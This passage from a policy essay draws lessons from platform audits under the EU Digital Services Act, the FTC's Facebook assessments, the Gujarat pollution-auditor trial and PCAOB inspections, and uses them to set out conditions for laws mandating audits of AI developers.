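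The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, saying it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Enforcement may still become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner who used to run consumer protection at the FTC.

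### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of scope because the European Commission publishes a list of the platforms and search engines that must be audited every year, which are those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine in August 2026. OpenAI will therefore have to pay for an audit of how ChatGPT meets the Act's duties on matters such as illegal content and risks to society, but the audit does not have to cover how well OpenAI protects its model weights.

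The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

The auditor grades each obligation as positive, positive with comments or negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

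| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Obligations graded positive | 72 per cent | 79 per cent |
| Obligations graded positive with comments | 17 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Obligations graded negative | 11 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Companies' services with a negative overall opinion | 84 per cent | 83 per cent |

The auditors' overall opinions barely changed, apparently because one failed obligation usually makes the whole opinion negative. But in the first round the auditors did find material inaccuracies in the transparency reports of nearly every platform, according to Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026).

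But the fall in negative grades from 11 to 6 per cent may exaggerate the improvement. The percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion, and this happened most often where a platform was already under investigation. An industry group that includes the big accounting firms had advised auditors that they should often withhold an opinion on an obligation the Commission was investigating, because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. EY accordingly gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no basis in the Act for withholding these opinions and points out that an independent opinion would be most useful on these obligations.

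The case of X, formerly Twitter, suggests that a platform can use this practice to avoid negative opinions. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry group's advice to give no opinion where the Commission was investigating, and gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced risks to society. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired another firm, BDO, which followed the group's advice in the second round. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, asks whether platforms have already captured their auditors. X may have had other reasons for the change, and only one other platform of the original 19 changed auditors that year. Still, KPMG's analysis shows that X received no negative grade on any obligation in the second round, and X did not have to fix anything to get that result.

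Holznagel also criticises the audit criteria. For Facebook, EY copied the text of the law and sometimes added the company's own definition of a vague term. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. A platform can therefore pass by defining "without undue delay" loosely and meeting that definition, much as a developer in Illinois could pass with a weak framework. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance about the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, which is a large omission because the algorithms determine what people see.

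Even FTI, the strictest auditor, concluded that X was giving researchers proper access to public data, although the Commission had already accused X of failing to do so. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching its transparency duties, including the duty to give researchers this access.

The third round of reports came out in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir's outlet built an AI search tool to help people read them.

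### Facebook's assessor and Cambridge Analytica

The FTC has been ordering outside assessments for much longer. Under its 2012 order, Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy programme. PwC reported favourably on the two-year periods that ended in February 2015 and February 2017.

In 2014, during the first of those periods, an outside developer used a quiz app to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Most of these people had never installed the app. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper report in December 2015, during the second period. PwC nevertheless concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance.

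The assessor's task helps explain this. PwC examined whether the controls Facebook had described were in place and working. At the time, Facebook deliberately let apps collect some data about a user's friends, so a developer could obtain a lot of data without bypassing any control. Outsiders can't tell how closely PwC looked at apps, because the public versions of its reports are heavily redacted. Critics of the FTC's older orders objected that assessors could rely too much on what managers told them.

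The FTC changed the assessor's task in its 2019 settlement with Facebook, which came with a $5 billion penalty. The assessor now has to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, may not rely primarily on management's statements, and must identify gaps in the programme. In 2023 the agency announced that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses, which it said posed substantial risks to the public. The agency also proposed stricter terms. Facebook's parent, Meta, contested the FTC's case.

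This is only one company's history, and the new instructions may not have caused the different result, because the assessor was also a different firm and Facebook was under far closer scrutiny. But the comparison is encouraging for anyone drafting an AI audit law, since the changes to the assessor's task were mostly changes in wording.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence about payment comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published in 2013. Certain factories there had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. As in most audit systems, the factory chose and paid the auditor.

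The trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half of them carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned the auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

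Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common kind of air pollution. Repeat measurements at the same factories showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors may have made up some of them without measuring anything.

Auditors working under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Many of them also audited factories in the other group, and they reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one. The false reports under the old system were therefore not just the work of a few incompetent or dishonest firms. The factories also cut their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Most of this modest reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear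 from the regulator.

The trial tested several changes together, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment removed the auditor's hope of being rehired for a lenient report, but the repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, because they made it risky to report a false reading. A legislature that adopted only central payment might get a much smaller effect.

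Some parts would carry over to AI better than others. A government could collect fees from developers and pay auditors from a common fund without knowing anything about machine learning. A second team could rerun a sample of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model, provided the developer kept that version and the auditor kept the prompts and settings. Assigning auditors at random is harder when only a handful of organisations are competent to audit a frontier developer and some of them already have ties to one. A regulator could still choose the auditor from those without a conflict of interest.

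The biggest difference from AI audits is that the Gujarat auditors' measurements could be repeated. The law limits how much dust a factory's smoke may contain, and a second measurement can expose a false one. Nobody can check in the same way whether a developer's precautions against catastrophe are adequate, or whether an auditor who judged them adequate was lenient or mistaken. The Gujarat method should therefore work best on the factual parts of an AI audit, such as how many people can copy the weights.

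### Inspecting the financial auditors

Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, has routinely inspected audit firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors reopen a selection of finished audits and look for serious deficiencies, meaning that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence.

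| Share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46 per cent | 39 per cent |
| The four largest firms | 26 per cent | 20 per cent |

The 39 per cent is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor did too little work, and the accounts themselves may still have been accurate. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. But these auditors fall short fairly often despite having detailed standards, long training and the prospect of an inspection. AI auditors are starting with none of the three, so there is no good reason to assume that their first reports will be more reliable.

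Inspections can also reveal poor work before a scandal does. In the Delve affair, by contrast, customers learned of the allegations about their audit reports only because of a leak.

### What a weak audit can still achieve

A defender of these mandates could reply that audits are not only for finding faults. A company that expects an auditor has to decide who is responsible for each duty, write down what it does and keep the evidence. KPMG's analysis of the platform audits offers some support. By the second year, compliance staff knew the law much better, and platforms that had been improvising had general frameworks for assessing risk. KPMG audits several of the platforms itself, so it has an interest in concluding that audits work, but the reports do describe specific changes.

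Audits can also make a company's private rules public. Holznagel learned from EY's report that Facebook counted up to 72 hours as "without undue delay" when it handled complaints. It blocked people who frequently posted illegal material for 24 hours once they reached seven violations in a year. EY did not object to either rule, but regulators and campaign groups can now object to them.

The same thing could happen at the company whose engineers keep model weights on their laptops. An auditor might ask for a list of everyone with a copy and never test whether it is complete. But someone at the company would still have to compile the list, and might be alarmed by how many people have copies.

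This is a good argument for having audits, but it gives little reason to trust a favourable report. Facebook had a privacy programme, written controls and an assessor, yet its users were no better protected against the quiz app. A favourable report may even do harm if it leads a regulator to scrutinise the company less.

### Four conditions for an AI audit law

These cases suggest that an audit mandate should meet four conditions. It should make clear who is required to have an audit, which New York's did not. Somebody other than the company should choose and pay the auditor, as in Gujarat. Somebody should check the auditors' work, and a regulator should read the reports and be able to act on them. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act compare as follows.

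| Condition | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Clear scope | Met | Met |
| Independent payment | Unmet | Unmet |
| Checks on auditors | Unmet | Met for licensed verifiers, unmet for the yearly auditors |
| A regulator that reads the reports | Unmet | Met for verifiers' reports |

Both set their scope by figures such as revenue, so a company can't escape an audit by changing how it describes its use of software. The audit criteria can still be unclear, as in Illinois, where the auditor applies the developer's own framework.

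Both let the developer choose and pay whoever audits it. They forbid fees that depend on the result, but so does the Digital Services Act, and X still replaced its auditor. Illinois does not meet the third condition, because nobody re-examines the auditors' work. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act can lose their licences, but this is a real check only if officials know when the work is bad. Officials would find out sooner if somebody repeated a sample of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

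On the fourth, Illinois officials see only a redacted report, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give federal officials access to each verifier's full report. Whether anybody would read it closely depends on staffing, which New York's experience suggests could be a problem. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) considers the bill a meaningful step but thinks oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records that developers make at the time of their decisions.

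Payment may be the easiest gap to close. Illinois already charges large developers the cost of administering its law, so it could collect the audit fee the same way and choose the auditor itself.
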